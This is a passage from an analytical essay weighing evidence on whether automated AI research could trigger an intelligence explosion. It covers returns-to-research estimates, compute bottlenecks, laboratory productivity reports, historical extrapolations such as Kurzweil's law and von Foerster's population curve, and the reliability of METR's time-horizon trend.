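Sceptics often cite these findings against an intelligence explosion, but the findings are consistent with r above 1. In the period that Bloom and his co-authors studied, chip density doubled about 20 times while the number of researchers grew 18-fold, or just over four doublings, so r for chip density was about 5. Forethought gives a similar figure for AI chips between 2006 and 2022, though it may be somewhat too high. Despite these high returns to research, progress in chips did not become explosive, because the industry's products didn't replace its researchers. Better chips ran better design tools, but people still did most of the designing. If AI replaces the researchers, progress in an industry with similar returns could accelerate.

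### Estimates from past AI research

Researchers usually estimate r for AI by comparing how quickly the computing power needed for a fixed task has fallen with how quickly the number of people working on the problem has grown. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) collects several results. The first two below come from Anson Ho and Parker Whitfill, and the third from Ege Erdil and colleagues.

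| Field | Central estimate of r | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Language models | 1.89 | 1.07–3.21 |
| Image recognition | 1.26 | 0.73–2.09 |
| Computer chess | 0.83 | 0.53–1.12 |

Forethought also reports an r of 3.5 for programs that solve logic puzzles and 1.1 for linear programming, a standard method for finding the best allocation of resources. For algorithms in general, the report compares a typical 28% annual improvement on large problems with growth of about 7% a year in American programming jobs and computer science degrees. This gives an r of 4, which Eth and Davidson advise readers to treat with great caution.

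Eth and Davidson then adjust the estimates for AI upwards. Most of the data measure the computing power needed to train a model to a fixed standard, so they leave out improvements made after training, such as better prompting and tools. Eth and Davidson think these might double r. The data also leave out abilities that earlier models couldn't have reached with any amount of computing power, which might double r again, and they arrive at a range of 1 to 4. Finally, they lower the range to between 0.5 and 2 for the case where the supply of chips stops growing, because past researchers got more computing power every year and might have found far fewer improvements without it.

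A range from half to double the critical value of 1 leaves almost entirely open whether r is above or below it. The adjustments rest on judgement and are larger than the distance between most of the original estimates and 1. The estimates do show that it isn't safe to assume r is well below 1 for AI software, though the slogan that ideas are getting harder to find might suggest it is.

Chan and colleagues calculate that if Ho and Whitfill's figures still held after AI had taken over all AI research, and nothing else slowed the research, the pace of progress would rise tenfold in about a year and a half. A year's worth of progress at today's pace would then take five weeks.

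### Could researchers run out of chips?

The main potential obstacle is a shortage of computing power for experiments. AI researchers have to test their ideas, and tests on large models use a lot of chips. If a large number of AI researchers had to share a fixed supply of chips, most might have to wait.

How serious this would be depends on the elasticity of substitution, σ, which measures how easily one input can replace another. Suppose researchers and computing power are equally important, and a laboratory starts with one unit of each. If σ is 0.5 and computing power stays fixed, a hundred times as many researchers would make research only 1.98 times as fast, and no number of researchers could make it more than twice as fast. If σ is 2, a hundred times as many would make it about 30 times as fast, and adding more could speed it up without limit. Economists call inputs complements when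 σ is below 1 and substitutes when it is above 1.

*Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?* (Whitfill and Wu, 2025) estimates σ from what OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek bought between 2014 and 2024. Computing power became much cheaper relative to researchers' pay in that time. A laboratory that can easily use chips in place of people should respond by buying far more computing power per employee, and these laboratories did. A 1% rise in pay relative to the price of computing went with about 2.6% more computing power per employee, which gives a σ of 2.58. This suggests that AI researchers could make up for a shortage of chips.

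Their second calculation starts from the idea that a useful experiment has to be nearly as large as the leading models. What matters is then the number of near-full-size experiments a laboratory can run:

E = x × (research compute)/(training compute)

The number x is higher if researchers can learn from smaller experiments. If an experiment at a thousandth of full size is just as informative, x is 1,000. Training runs grew so fast that each full-size experiment became more expensive relative to researchers' pay, even though each calculation became cheaper. Yet the laboratories devoted a growing share of their spending to computing, apparently because they couldn't replace the experiments with researchers. This time the estimate of σ is −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. If σ is zero, extra researchers contribute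 nothing unless the number of experiments also grows.

So the same purchases support opposite conclusions, depending on whether research requires a certain amount of computing power or a certain number of large experiments. If σ is above 1, the condition for an explosion is still that λ is larger than β. If σ is below 1, a software-only explosion is possible only if progress would accelerate even with a fixed number of human researchers. Whitfill and Wu find that condition fairly implausible.

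They don't choose between the two calculations. They have better data for the first, but if it were right, accounting for the size of training runs should not have changed the answer, and it changed it a lot. This seems to favour the second. But the second relies heavily on their weakest data, a single press report that OpenAI spent a third as much on research computing as on training in 2024. They applied that ratio to every laboratory and every year, which amounts to assuming that the number of full-size experiments never changed. Epoch AI's Josh You later estimated that 90% of OpenAI's research and development computing in 2024 went on work other than the final training of released models. A constant error in the ratio would not matter, but if the ratio changed over time, both estimates could be wrong.

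The first estimate is not very secure either. When Whitfill and Wu calculated the price of computing differently, σ fell from 2.58 to 0.89, crossing the threshold of 1. This is not surprising with only 27 observations from four companies. Cunningham and colleagues, who include both Whitfill and Wu, call the findings inconclusive.

### Ways round the shortage

Forethought argues that AI systems doing research could make progress without more chips. They could check each experiment for mistakes before running it, stop it as soon as the result was clear, and study the results more thoroughly than people have time to. They could also concentrate on improvements that require little computing, such as better tools for existing models. Finally, they could extrapolate from small experiments, as OpenAI did when it predicted some properties of GPT-4 from models trained with less than a thousandth of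 its computing power.

Eth and Davidson also argue that with better algorithms, experiments need less computing power, so researchers might one day run an experiment the size of GPT-3 on a laptop. Whitfill and Wu allow for this in their second calculation and find that it doesn't help. Better algorithms make both the experiments and the leading model more powerful, so the experiments are no closer to full size than before. Running GPT-3-sized experiments on a laptop would be useful only if researchers could still learn something from them about much more advanced systems. The argument about extrapolation is stronger, because Whitfill and Wu assume that x stays fixed. If AI researchers kept learning more from smaller experiments, x would rise and the shortage would ease.

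The computing shortage might also begin only after progress had sped up. Epoch AI wrote that a software-driven acceleration would last until computing became the bottleneck, and that nobody had a good estimate of how long that would take. Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* quotes this passage and disputes it. Whitfill similarly wrote in an online discussion that σ might fall as research grew. An explosion could then run for a while and fizzle out when σ dropped below 1.

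A less familiar problem is that many past improvements only worked on large models. Hans Gundlach and colleagues retrained older kinds of language model with and without particular innovations. They could account for an efficiency gain of nearly 7,000-fold between 2012 and 2023, but by Tadepalli's reading, only about 2.6-fold would have been available without an increase in scale. If that is typical, freezing the supply of chips would cut off most software progress too. However, Cunningham and colleagues point out that researchers may have looked for methods that suit large models because they expected to have more chips. With a fixed supply, they might have looked for different methods and found them.

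### More workers or more kinds of work

The models so far treat halving the cost of running an AI as equivalent to doubling the number of researchers. Tadepalli objects that this makes quality and quantity interchangeable. This would mean that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models.

He therefore divides AI research into many tasks and distinguishes two ways AI can improve. It can become more capable, by which he means able to do a larger share of the tasks, or more efficient, which means doing more work on those tasks with the same computing power. A software-driven explosion requires both capability and efficiency to grow fast enough.

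If only efficiency improves, AI finishes its own tasks almost instantly, but people still have to do the rest. If only capability improves, AI can do more kinds of work, but the same chips have to cover all of them. The number of AI systems doing research then doesn't grow, and a fixed number can't keep up as research gets harder.

Each kind of improvement has its own r, which is easy to calculate for efficiency. Tadepalli estimates that the efficiency of AI on fixed tasks has been growing about 2.5-fold a year, and staff numbers at leading laboratories about 2.4-fold. The ratio of these growth rates, measured in doublings, gives an r of 1.07.

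Capability is harder, because nobody has a complete list of the tasks that make up AI research. Tadepalli uses METR's time horizon instead:

1. Since 2023, the horizon has doubled about every 131 days. He attributes 46% of this growth to better software and the rest to more computing power.
2. From the lengths of 96 of METR's tasks, he estimates that each doubling of the horizon lets AI take over about 60% of the work that still requires people.
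3. As the human share of the work shrinks, people can concentrate on what is left, so the limit they place on the speed of research rises.

The resulting returns for capability are 3.45, well above 1. Each doubling of cumulative research effort would raise the limit that human work sets on research speed about 11-fold, but research would speed up by that much only if there were enough AI labour to reach the new limit.

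To see how uncertain this is, Tadepalli repeated the calculation 200,000 times with inputs drawn at random from plausible ranges. Capability returns were above 1 in 85% of these draws, efficiency returns in 56%, and both in 49%. The 49% depends on the ranges, which he chose to cover the published evidence, and he stresses that it is not the probability of an explosion.

The simulations are more useful for showing what matters most, which is the rate of efficiency progress. Efficiency had the lower returns in 80% of the draws. An explosion never occurred in the fifth of draws with the slowest efficiency progress, but it occurred in 85% of the fifth with the fastest. Learning the true rate of efficiency progress would remove 45% of the uncertainty about the outcome, more than learning everything else combined. Current estimates of that rate range from about 1.1-fold to 3.2-fold a year.

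Tadepalli's result about capability is less certain than its margin suggests. It assumes that an AI laboratory's work is divided between short and long tasks in the same way as METR's test, which consists of self-contained problems. The model also leaves out computing power for experiments, so no simulation can fail because of a shortage of it, which is Whitfill and Wu's concern. The model may also understate what AI could contribute, because AI never takes over research completely, and an AI with far better judgement than any person about which ideas to pursue would count only as an efficient worker. Tadepalli acknowledges these limits and says that fully automated research needs a different model.

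### Loops through chips and money

A software-only explosion is the hardest case for singularitarians to prove, because it assumes nobody adds chips. In *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*, Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) study what happens when progress in one field helps research in others. Better software helps engineers design chips, and better chips help researchers improve software. More capable AI also raises economic output, some of which pays for more research.

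Loops that are each too weak to sustain an acceleration can be strong enough together. Cunningham and colleagues express the condition as a sum that must exceed 1. For illustration, if the software loop contributes 0.6, income spent on computers and data for training contributes 0.3, and income spent on computing for research contributes 0.2, the total is 1.1 and progress accelerates.

In a simulation that Davidson and his co-authors matched to recent trends, AI took over all software research and only 5% of the work in other sectors, and the model reached a singularity within six years. Jobs that AI couldn't do didn't prevent this if AI took over the others quickly enough. The result shows that software might need little help from the rest of the economy. It isn't a forecast that AI will take over all software research or that output will become infinite.

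The loops through chips and money are also slower. *Once AI Research is Automated, Will AI Progress Accelerate?*, Davidson's earlier, non-mathematical comparison for Forethought, gives about a 50% chance that the software loop could sustain acceleration alone. The figures are 65% for improving chip technology and 80% for producing more chips. The loops most likely to work therefore depend on factories, and also on people's consent. Cunningham and colleagues note that local opposition led to the cancellation of at least 20 American data centre projects in the first three months of 2026.

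### What the laboratories report

Estimates of r describe what would happen once AI did most of the research. AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of the research AI does now, but the figures measure very different things.

Some evidence concerns how much work AI does. Anthropic found that AI completed 26% of its research and development work with only high-level supervision. The figure comes from a list of 378 kinds of task, which staff weighted by the time people spent on each and rated by how far AI had taken it over. This is better than counting code, because it covers the whole job. But the company published only the totals, so outsiders can't check the ratings or see which tasks remain. The share also doesn't measure how much AI speeds up the work. If AI did 26% of the work instantly and people did the rest at their old pace, the whole would go only 1.35 times as fast.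 The real speed-up might be higher, since AI also helps with much of the rest.

In *When AI Builds Itself* (2026), Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic report that the company's engineers each added about eight times as many lines of code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. But a longer program is not necessarily a better one, and the figure leaves out the time people spend checking what AI has written and the research that isn't programming.

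Favaro and Clark also tested judgement by comparing the decisions that Claude models made during AI research with those of human researchers. Models from 2025 did better than the researchers about half the time, and Claude Mythos Preview did better 64% of the time in April 2026. This matters because choosing what to do next is the part of research that people have delegated least. Still, choosing a good next step is much easier than running a good research programme, in which many decisions depend on one another and it may take months to find out whether the first was right.

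In July 2026, OpenAI said that the share of its research computing power used to run coding AI internally had grown 100-fold in six months. A company would hardly do this unless it thought the AI was useful. But the figure doesn't include the starting share. A 100-fold increase would transform a laboratory if the share rose from 0.1% to 10%, but would hardly affect it if the share rose from 0.001% to 0.1%.

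The most direct evidence on speed comes from workers' own estimates. Staff at Anthropic estimated that Claude made them about four times as productive, according to the company's report on Claude Mythos Preview. Technical workers in a 2026 METR survey gave figures between 1.4 and 2 times. Such estimates are unreliable. In a 2025 METR trial, experienced programmers took longer when they used AI but believed it had saved them time.

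Results on specific problems are mixed. AI systems often beat people given 8 to 40 hours to make a program run faster or a model train better. But Chan and colleagues report that GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's debugging problems that experienced researchers can solve in hours or days. An early success was modest. Whitfill and Wu note that Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve system found improvements that cut a language model's training time by 1%.

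Clark (2026), in *Automating AI Research*, gave a more than 60% chance that an AI system could build its own successor without human involvement by the end of 2028. Clark co-founded Anthropic and knows its systems well, though the company benefits if people believe its products are powerful. Even if he is right, software progress alone would keep accelerating only if r were above 1.

### How much a better model must help

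Cunningham and colleagues tried to work out whether today's loop is strong enough to keep accelerating without additional staff or chips. They follow an improvement once round the loop. Better algorithms make AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more research effort leads to better algorithms. The loop sustains itself if

(returns to research) × (gain in effort from capability) × (gain in capability from efficiency) > 1

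They measure capability in points on the Epoch Capabilities Index, where GPT-5 scores 150. They set the first term to 1 because algorithmic efficiency and research inputs both seem to have roughly tripled each year. They set the last term to 6.5, so doubling efficiency raises a model's score by about 4.5 points.

The middle term then has to be at least 1/6.5, or about 0.15, which means each extra point of capability has to raise research productivity by about 15%. Over 4.5 points, this compounds to roughly a doubling, which is enough to achieve the next doubling of efficiency. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than Claude Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would meet the condition if switching from 4.7 to 4.8 made its research 15% more productive.

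Nobody has measured that directly. Cunningham and colleagues therefore compare Opus 4.8 with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025 and scores 16 points lower. They assume that AI gave engineers no clear benefit at the start of this period and made them four times as productive by the end, as Anthropic's staff reported. That is a productivity gain of about 9% per point. Productivity would have had to rise roughly tenfold to reach the threshold.

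The 9% figure is probably too high for the past. Cunningham and colleagues think the staff overestimated their gains, and engineers' work is only part of what research requires. By one estimate, salaries make up about a third of the cost of developing a model. If labour accounts for a third of research effort, making it four times as productive raises effort only about 1.6-fold, or about 3% per point.

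But 9% could also be too low for the present, because it averages over 16 points. If the whole fourfold gain came from the last eight points, the recent figure would be about 17%, just above the threshold. Cunningham and colleagues expect the benefit per point to be rising. They observe that the step from GPT-4 to GPT-5 helped researchers much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2, neither of which was useful to them.

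The threshold is uncertain too. Estimates of how fast algorithms are improving go up to tenfold a year. If that is right and research inputs have only been tripling, the returns to research are about 2 and the threshold falls to about 7%, below the 9% estimate. If research inputs have been growing faster, as OpenAI's 100-fold increase might suggest, the threshold rises again. The calculation is useful for identifying what to measure, but the conclusion that the loop is still too weak depends on numbers that could easily be off by a factor of two.

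The loop could also accelerate in one area and not in others. AI is best at improvements that a computer can test quickly, and some of these have a low limit. If code uses a chip at 50% of its capacity, no programmer can make it more than twice as fast. Progress might come in spurts as AI exhausts one kind of improvement after another. Cunningham and colleagues add that the gains might be largely confined to work that is easy to check. The economist Benjamin Jones (2025) similarly argues that the speed-up in any field of research depends on how many of the tasks AI can do, how well it does them, and how much the remaining tasks slow down the rest.

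### Naam's case against an explosion

In *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?*, the technologist and science-fiction author Ramez Naam (2026) draws a firmer conclusion from the same model. He thinks the loop would have to be 5 to 10 times stronger to sustain itself, let alone run away. Naam, usually an optimist about technology, expects AI to keep improving faster than almost any other technology and doubts only that it will suddenly leap to superintelligence.

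Naam argues that AI is already superhuman at some narrow tasks, but that real research is harder than benchmarks suggest. In his view, impressive figures, such as the amount of code AI writes, translate into much smaller gains in actual progress. Keeping up the present pace takes exponentially more resources, and as ideas get harder to find, better AI may be necessary just to stop progress from slowing down. He sees no sign so far of runaway progress.

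His estimate of the loop's strength is reasonable. If Anthropic's fourfold gain applies only to the third of research effort that comes from labour, the benefit of 3% per point is about a fifth of the threshold, at the optimistic end of his range. His distinction between impressive figures and actual progress also fits most of what the laboratories have published.

The argument about resources is weaker. Research inputs have been growing exponentially, but so has efficiency, and r is the growth rate of efficiency divided by that of inputs. If both triple every year, r is 1, exactly at the threshold. If inputs only double while efficiency triples, r is about 1.6. We should therefore expect rising costs whether or not an explosion is possible. The important question is whether AI could supply those inputs more cheaply than companies can hire people.

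The absence of a runaway so far is also weak evidence about what happens when people do much less of the work. In Tadepalli's model, human work holds back the whole process until AI has taken over most of the tasks. Cunningham and colleagues, whose model Naam uses, do not rule out a self-sustaining acceleration in the near future, and Chan and colleagues think newer systems are probably approaching the threshold. Naam accepts that he might be wrong and points out that forecasters have repeatedly underestimated AI.

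A loop that can't sustain itself still makes progress faster, because each improvement leads to further, smaller ones. A loop of strength s, below 1, multiplies the original gain by

1/(1 − s)

If the loop has between a tenth and a fifth of the strength it needs to sustain itself, as Naam thinks, it adds between 11% and 25% to the gain. Cunningham and colleagues' figure of 9% per point puts the loop at a little over half the required strength, which more than doubles the gain. Small changes matter more as the loop gets close to the required strength. At 80% of that strength it multiplies the gain by five, and at 90% by ten, so progress could become very fast before the loop could be called self-sustaining.

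The blogger and economist Noah Smith, who published Naam's essay, doubts that the dispute matters much in practice. He expects the AI of 2040 to look godlike whether or not there is an intelligence explosion. He may be right about 2040, but an explosion would leave governments much less time to adapt.

Much of the disagreement could be settled with information that AI companies already have or could collect. Naam asks for more of it, as do Cunningham and colleagues. The most convincing test would be to give research teams randomly chosen amounts of labour and computing power and compare their progress, but this would be expensive. As a cheaper alternative, Cunningham and colleagues suggest that companies ask their research managers how much more progress they would make with twice as many researchers, twice as much computing power, and both. If extra researchers alone would hardly help but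 doubling both would help a lot, a vast workforce of AI researchers would probably spend much of its time waiting for computing power.

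## Whether past progress shows a smooth curve that will continue

Without such experiments, people who forecast AI progress mostly extend a curve from the past. How far they can safely extend it depends on what has sustained that progress and how well it has been measured.

### Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns

Kurzweil set out the best-known argument for extending the curve in a 2001 essay, *The Law of Accelerating Returns*. He accepted that any single technology follows an S-curve, but argued that as it levels off, engineers have more reason to look for a replacement, which starts its own S-curve with a higher ceiling. Computing had already gone through punch-card machines, relays, vacuum tubes, transistors and integrated circuits, and the computing power that $1,000 could buy kept rising throughout. By Kurzweil's count, that power doubled every three years at the start of the twentieth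 century, every two years in the middle and every year at the end.

This is a good answer to the claim that AI must level off soon because every technology does, but only if a replacement exists, arrives in time and brings a large enough improvement. Suppose each technology ends up ten times as good as the one before. If a new one takes over every ten years, progress is roughly exponential. If the replacements take 10 years, then 20, then 40, progress slows, even though a better technology always eventually arrives.

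Sometimes no new technology takes over when an old one stops improving. Passenger aircraft got faster for half a century as jets replaced propellers, but today's airliners are no faster than the Boeing 707 of 1958. Concorde was faster, but it was expensive to run and airlines retired it in 2003.

The physicist Theodore Modis, who had fitted S-curves to data as varied as car sales and Mozart's compositions, thought Kurzweil had mistaken the first half of an S-curve for an exponential. Modis had compiled a list of 28 milestones in the history of the universe, from the Big Bang to the internet, and Kurzweil used it as evidence of acceleration. Modis argued that an S-curve also fitted the list, with the fastest change near the end of the twentieth century, so change should now be slowing down. The milestones are weak evidence for either curve. People know far more about recent events than distant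 ones, so any such list will probably get more crowded towards the present.

Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves objected in *The Singularity Isn't Near* (2011) that Kurzweil's law only describes the past and could stop holding at any time. They also argued that fast computers are not enough, because software as capable as a person would require a detailed understanding of how the mind works. They expected a "complexity brake" to slow that research, since the more scientists learn about a natural system, the more specialised knowledge they need to make further progress.

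Kurzweil replied within days. He compared his law to the laws of thermodynamics, which predict how a gas will behave although nobody can predict the path of a single molecule. He denied that software was lagging behind, citing a production-planning problem that computers solved 43 million times faster in 2003 than in 1988. Faster processors accounted for a factor of about 1,000 and better algorithms for about 43,000. He also thought the brain's design couldn't be as complicated as Allen feared, because the human genome compresses to only about 50 million bytes.

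The comparison with gases is unconvincing. Physicists can derive a gas's behaviour from that of its enormous number of similar molecules, but Kurzweil's law has no such derivation and is based on only a handful of changes in technology. Kurzweil has been closer to right than Allen about software, because today's language models learned from data, without the detailed theory of the mind that Allen thought developers would need first.

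### The population curve that reached infinity in November 2026

In 1960 Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, of the University of Illinois, extended a much older curve. They collected 24 estimates of world population, from the time of Christ to 1958, and fitted this formula to them:

N = 179 billion / (2026.87 − t)^0.99

Here N is the number of people and t is the year. The population becomes infinite at t = 2026.87, which is 13 November 2026. Since the power is almost exactly 1, the population is roughly 179 billion divided by the number of years left until that date, so it doubles each time half the remaining time passes.

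In most species, crowding makes survival harder. Von Foerster and his colleagues based their formula on the suggestion that people, because they can communicate, cooperate and get better at supporting themselves as their numbers grow. The percentage growth rate then rises with the population A, which gives the equation dA/dt = kAʳ, with r slightly above 2.

The typical error was only 7%, and the prediction seemed to have become more precise over the centuries. They calculated that, with the evidence of his own time, Charlemagne could have predicted the date to within 300 years, Elizabeth I to within 110 and Napoleon to within 30. They put their own margin at about ten years. They were extending two thousand years of data by only about 4%, which sounds cautious.

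On 13 November 2026 there were about 8.3 billion people. The table compares the formula with United Nations estimates.

| Year | Formula (billions) | Actual (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| 1960 | 2.8 | 3.0 |
| 1980 | 4.0 | 4.4 |
| 2000 | 6.9 | 6.2 |
| 2010 | 10.9 | 7.0 |
| 2020 | 26.6 | 7.9 |
| 2025 | 96 | 8.2 |

The population stayed above the formula's figure until the mid-1990s, so someone who checked only the number of people would have thought the forecast was still on course after 35 years. The problem was visible much earlier in the growth rate. The formula required it to rise from 1.5% a year in 1960 to 3.7% in 2000, but it peaked at a little over 2% in the 1960s, fell below the formula's rate in about 1975, and is now under 1%.

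Von Foerster and his colleagues warned that people would be "squeezed to death" rather than starve unless the average family shrank to slightly more than two children. They thought this would take a deliberate system of control. Families did shrink to about that size, mostly because parents wanted fewer children.

The formula also fails when extended backward, putting the first human being about 200 billion years ago, long before the universe began. Its inventors noticed this and explained that people in the distant past could not communicate well enough for the formula to apply. They were right to limit the formula to the period when its mechanism worked, but they did not consider that the mechanism might also stop working in the future.

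A close fit to a long history is therefore not enough to justify an extrapolation. The population curve held as long as larger populations grew faster, and no one could have told from the figures up to 1958 that this was about to change. AI could depart from its curve in a similar way if investors lost interest or governments restricted research. Better AI might then no longer lead to more research, and progress would fall below the curve even though the technology could still improve.

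The failure is not a reason to expect every such curve to break soon, though. Someone who objected in 1700 that population growth couldn't keep speeding up would have been right eventually, but only after more than 250 years.

### Why early data cannot reveal a ceiling

Von Foerster's formula was already badly wrong about the growth rate, and that error gave a warning. An S-curve gives much less warning when its ceiling is far away. For example, an S-curve that starts at 1 and has a ceiling of 1,000 is almost the same as the matching exponential up to 10. When the exponential reaches 100, the S-curve is at about 91, only 9% lower.

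Estimating the ceiling from such data is even harder than detecting that there is one. Suppose a forecaster knows the starting level and growth rate exactly, and measures the quantity when exponential growth would have brought it to 100. A measurement of 91 implies a ceiling of about 1,000, 95 implies about 1,900, and 99 implies about 9,800. A measurement of 100 implies no ceiling. An error of a few per cent can therefore change the estimated ceiling tenfold or suggest that there is none.

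METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* does not use an S-curve for AI progress because METR had seen no sign of a slowdown, and without one, tiny differences in the data lead to very different estimates of the ceiling. That is a good reason not to trust any particular estimate, but it is not evidence that no ceiling exists.

### An S-curve for METR's time horizons

The most widely used curve in AI forecasting tracks METR's time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). They timed skilled people on a set of tasks, gave the same tasks to AI models, and found that the horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. An exponential fitted the results much better than a straight line or a hyperbola.

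Ge, Bastani and Bastani argued in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (February 2026) that the data supported a plateau just as well. They fitted an S-curve to the horizons of 15 leading models, from GPT-2 to GPT-5.1-Codex-Max. The curve was steepest on 6 June 2025, which would mean progress was already slowing.

The S-curve typically missed the measured horizons by about 5 minutes, and METR's exponential by 18. But this comparison is unfair, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge. METR fitted its curve to the logarithms of the horizons, so an error of a factor of two counts equally for every model, while Ge and colleagues fitted the S-curve to the horizons themselves. The early models had horizons of seconds, so even a tenfold error on one of them hardly affects the fit. The shape of the S-curve therefore depends almost entirely on the few most recent models.

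They also proposed a more interesting model, which treats a system's capability as a product:

capability = base × (1 + reasoning)

The base is what a language model can do without special training in reasoning. That training, which OpenAI introduced with its o1 model in September 2024, taught models to work through a problem in writing before answering. In the forecast, each part follows its own S-curve, with the steepest point estimated at November 2024 for the base and June 2026 for reasoning. It is almost the same as METR's exponential until about July 2026, and then levels off.

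Ge and colleagues prove that the product of S-curves that take off one after another keeps growing roughly exponentially until the last one passes its steepest point. This is the mechanism behind Kurzweil's law, but Kurzweil expects another S-curve to begin, whereas Ge and colleagues leave that question to people who know the technology. They say that continued exponential growth is plausible and that they mainly want to show how fragile such forecasts are.

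### How the plateau forecast has fared

An S-curve is steepest halfway to its ceiling. The best models in mid-2025 had horizons between one and a half and two hours, so the simple S-curve implies a ceiling of roughly three or four hours. Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025 and not among the 15 models, already had a horizon of about five hours. Eleven days after the date on the paper, METR published an estimate of about 12 hours for its successor, Opus 4.6. That estimate was very uncertain, but even the low end of its range, 5.3 hours, was above the implied ceiling.

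The simple S-curve was clearly wrong. In May 2026, METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview to its graph and warned that its tasks could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours.

The two-part model is harder to judge because it forecast a plateau only from mid-2026. The evidence since then is against a plateau, at least for tasks that a computer can check. In September, METR (2026) evaluated Claude Mythos 5.2 before its release and considered it a substantial step above Fable 5.1 on such tasks. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR also estimated that Anthropic's models have been improving about twice as fast since October 2025 as in the year and a half before.

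Ge and colleagues could reply that their model predicts a plateau only if nobody makes another breakthrough as important as reasoning, and that perhaps somebody has. But that reply would make the forecast almost impossible to refute, because its defenders could attribute any further progress to a breakthrough.

Forecasters who extended the exponential have also been wrong, usually by expecting too little. In January 2026, Cotra predicted that the longest horizon would be about 24 hours at the end of the year (*I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, 2026). The long-run trend pointed to somewhat less than 20 hours, but Cotra had raised the figure in case progress was speeding up. Seven weeks later, Opus 4.6 was already halfway to 24 hours, and the forecast looked much too low.

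A forecast of how well models do without writing out their reasoning missed by even more. Researchers using data up to April 2026 expected that the time horizon for such work could pass 7 minutes by 2028 and might reach 30 minutes by the end of the decade. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon*, a later test with the same set of tasks, found that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra probably already had a horizon of 15 to 40 minutes. The forecast was off by years, although the estimate is rough because the model solved so many of the tasks.

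These errors do not show that the curve will keep getting steeper. *METR Time Horizons*, a post on LessWrong from early 2026, calculated that horizons were growing about tenfold a year, up from about threefold before 2024. The post linked the faster pace to reinforcement learning, and forecast that progress would slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a sizable share of computing budgets. A developer that raises the share from 1% to 50% increases reinforcement learning fiftyfold, but cannot repeat that increase. After that, reinforcement learning can grow only about as fast as the whole budget. So a single change can cause a period of unusually fast growth, and the curve can then return to its old slope without approaching any ceiling.

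### How reliable the measurements are

The trend in time horizons is more reliable than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) examines METR's estimates of how long people take to complete tasks. METR averages the times of the people who succeed and treats the result as exact. Including failed attempts raises the horizons by 28–47%. If METR's testers were all unusually fast or unusually slow, the horizons could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. But the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, because an error that multiplies every horizon by the same number doesn't affect how quickly they double.

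METR's estimate of the doubling time would be skewed if it gave its hardest tasks to its best people. Those tasks would then seem shorter than they are for a typical professional, and the newest models' horizons would be too low compared with those of older models. Nobody outside METR has the data to check this.

Nguyen and Fithian, who found that 2-minute and 30-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI, do not dispute the exponential growth either. They estimated each AI's ability directly from the tasks it solved, without converting it into minutes. After they rescaled these abilities, the graph was almost identical to METR's, so the conversion does not explain the rise. As with chess ratings, though, ability rises in a straight line, and the growth is exponential only when measured in minutes.

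They also found that an AI attempting the same task several times succeeds every time or fails every time in 83% of cases. If success depended only on task length and chance, the figure would be about 60%. METR reports a similar pattern for GPT-5, which had a horizon of a little over two hours. On tasks of about that length, it always succeeded at a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. A model with a two-hour horizon can therefore do some kinds of two-hour work reliably and other kinds not at all, rather than having an even chance at each task.

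The largest problem is a shortage of difficult tasks. The longest tasks in the set that Nguyen and Fithian analysed take people about 30 hours, and METR relied on experts' guesses for 29% of the whole set because it could not get reliable timings. As models solve nearly all the tasks, the results depend more and more on how METR analyses the few that remain. METR (2026) reported in March that correcting one modelling mistake lowered the horizons of recent models by up to 20%, with a smaller effect on older ones. The range for Opus 4.6, from 5.3 to 66 hours, covers more than three doublings, so a levelling-off within it could go unnoticed for a year or more at the old pace of progress.

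### Beyond tasks that a computer can check

METR published its latest results on 20 November 2026. In *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) present evidence about the abilities that matter most for AI research and warn that these are getting harder to measure. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that the new task set includes much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

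The results were much less impressive where success required judgement. METR asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff found none of the designs useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But they are improving. Newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 are "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, while the models of a year ago were clearly below it. METR's Matt Putz expects trends in such work to remain hard to establish because somebody has to judge each result.

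Even in computing, METR's tasks are tidier than most jobs. They come with complete instructions and a clear definition of success, and people and models both start without any background knowledge. METR therefore compares a two-hour task to two hours of work by a new employee or freelancer, not by someone who already knows the project. It has also found that models do considerably worse when a person judges the whole result than when automated tests check it.

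Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, argues that AI models' time horizons are much shorter in actual use than on benchmarks, and that the gap is growing. He uses the 80% horizon, the length of task that a model completes four times out of five. Extending METR's trend with scores from the Epoch Capabilities Index gave the best models an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours in September 2026. From data on how the companies' own staff use AI, Naam calculates horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and 9 minutes at Google.

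Those figures compare the best models anywhere with the ones that OpenAI and Google were using. When Naam compares the same models, the gap shrinks from 133-fold to 33-fold for OpenAI, and from 177-fold to 41-fold for Google. The remaining gap is still very large, but much of it may come from the choice of an 80% success rate. OpenAI reported in November that its agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. The 50% horizon for this work is therefore probably around two hours or more, at least ten times as long as the 80% horizon.

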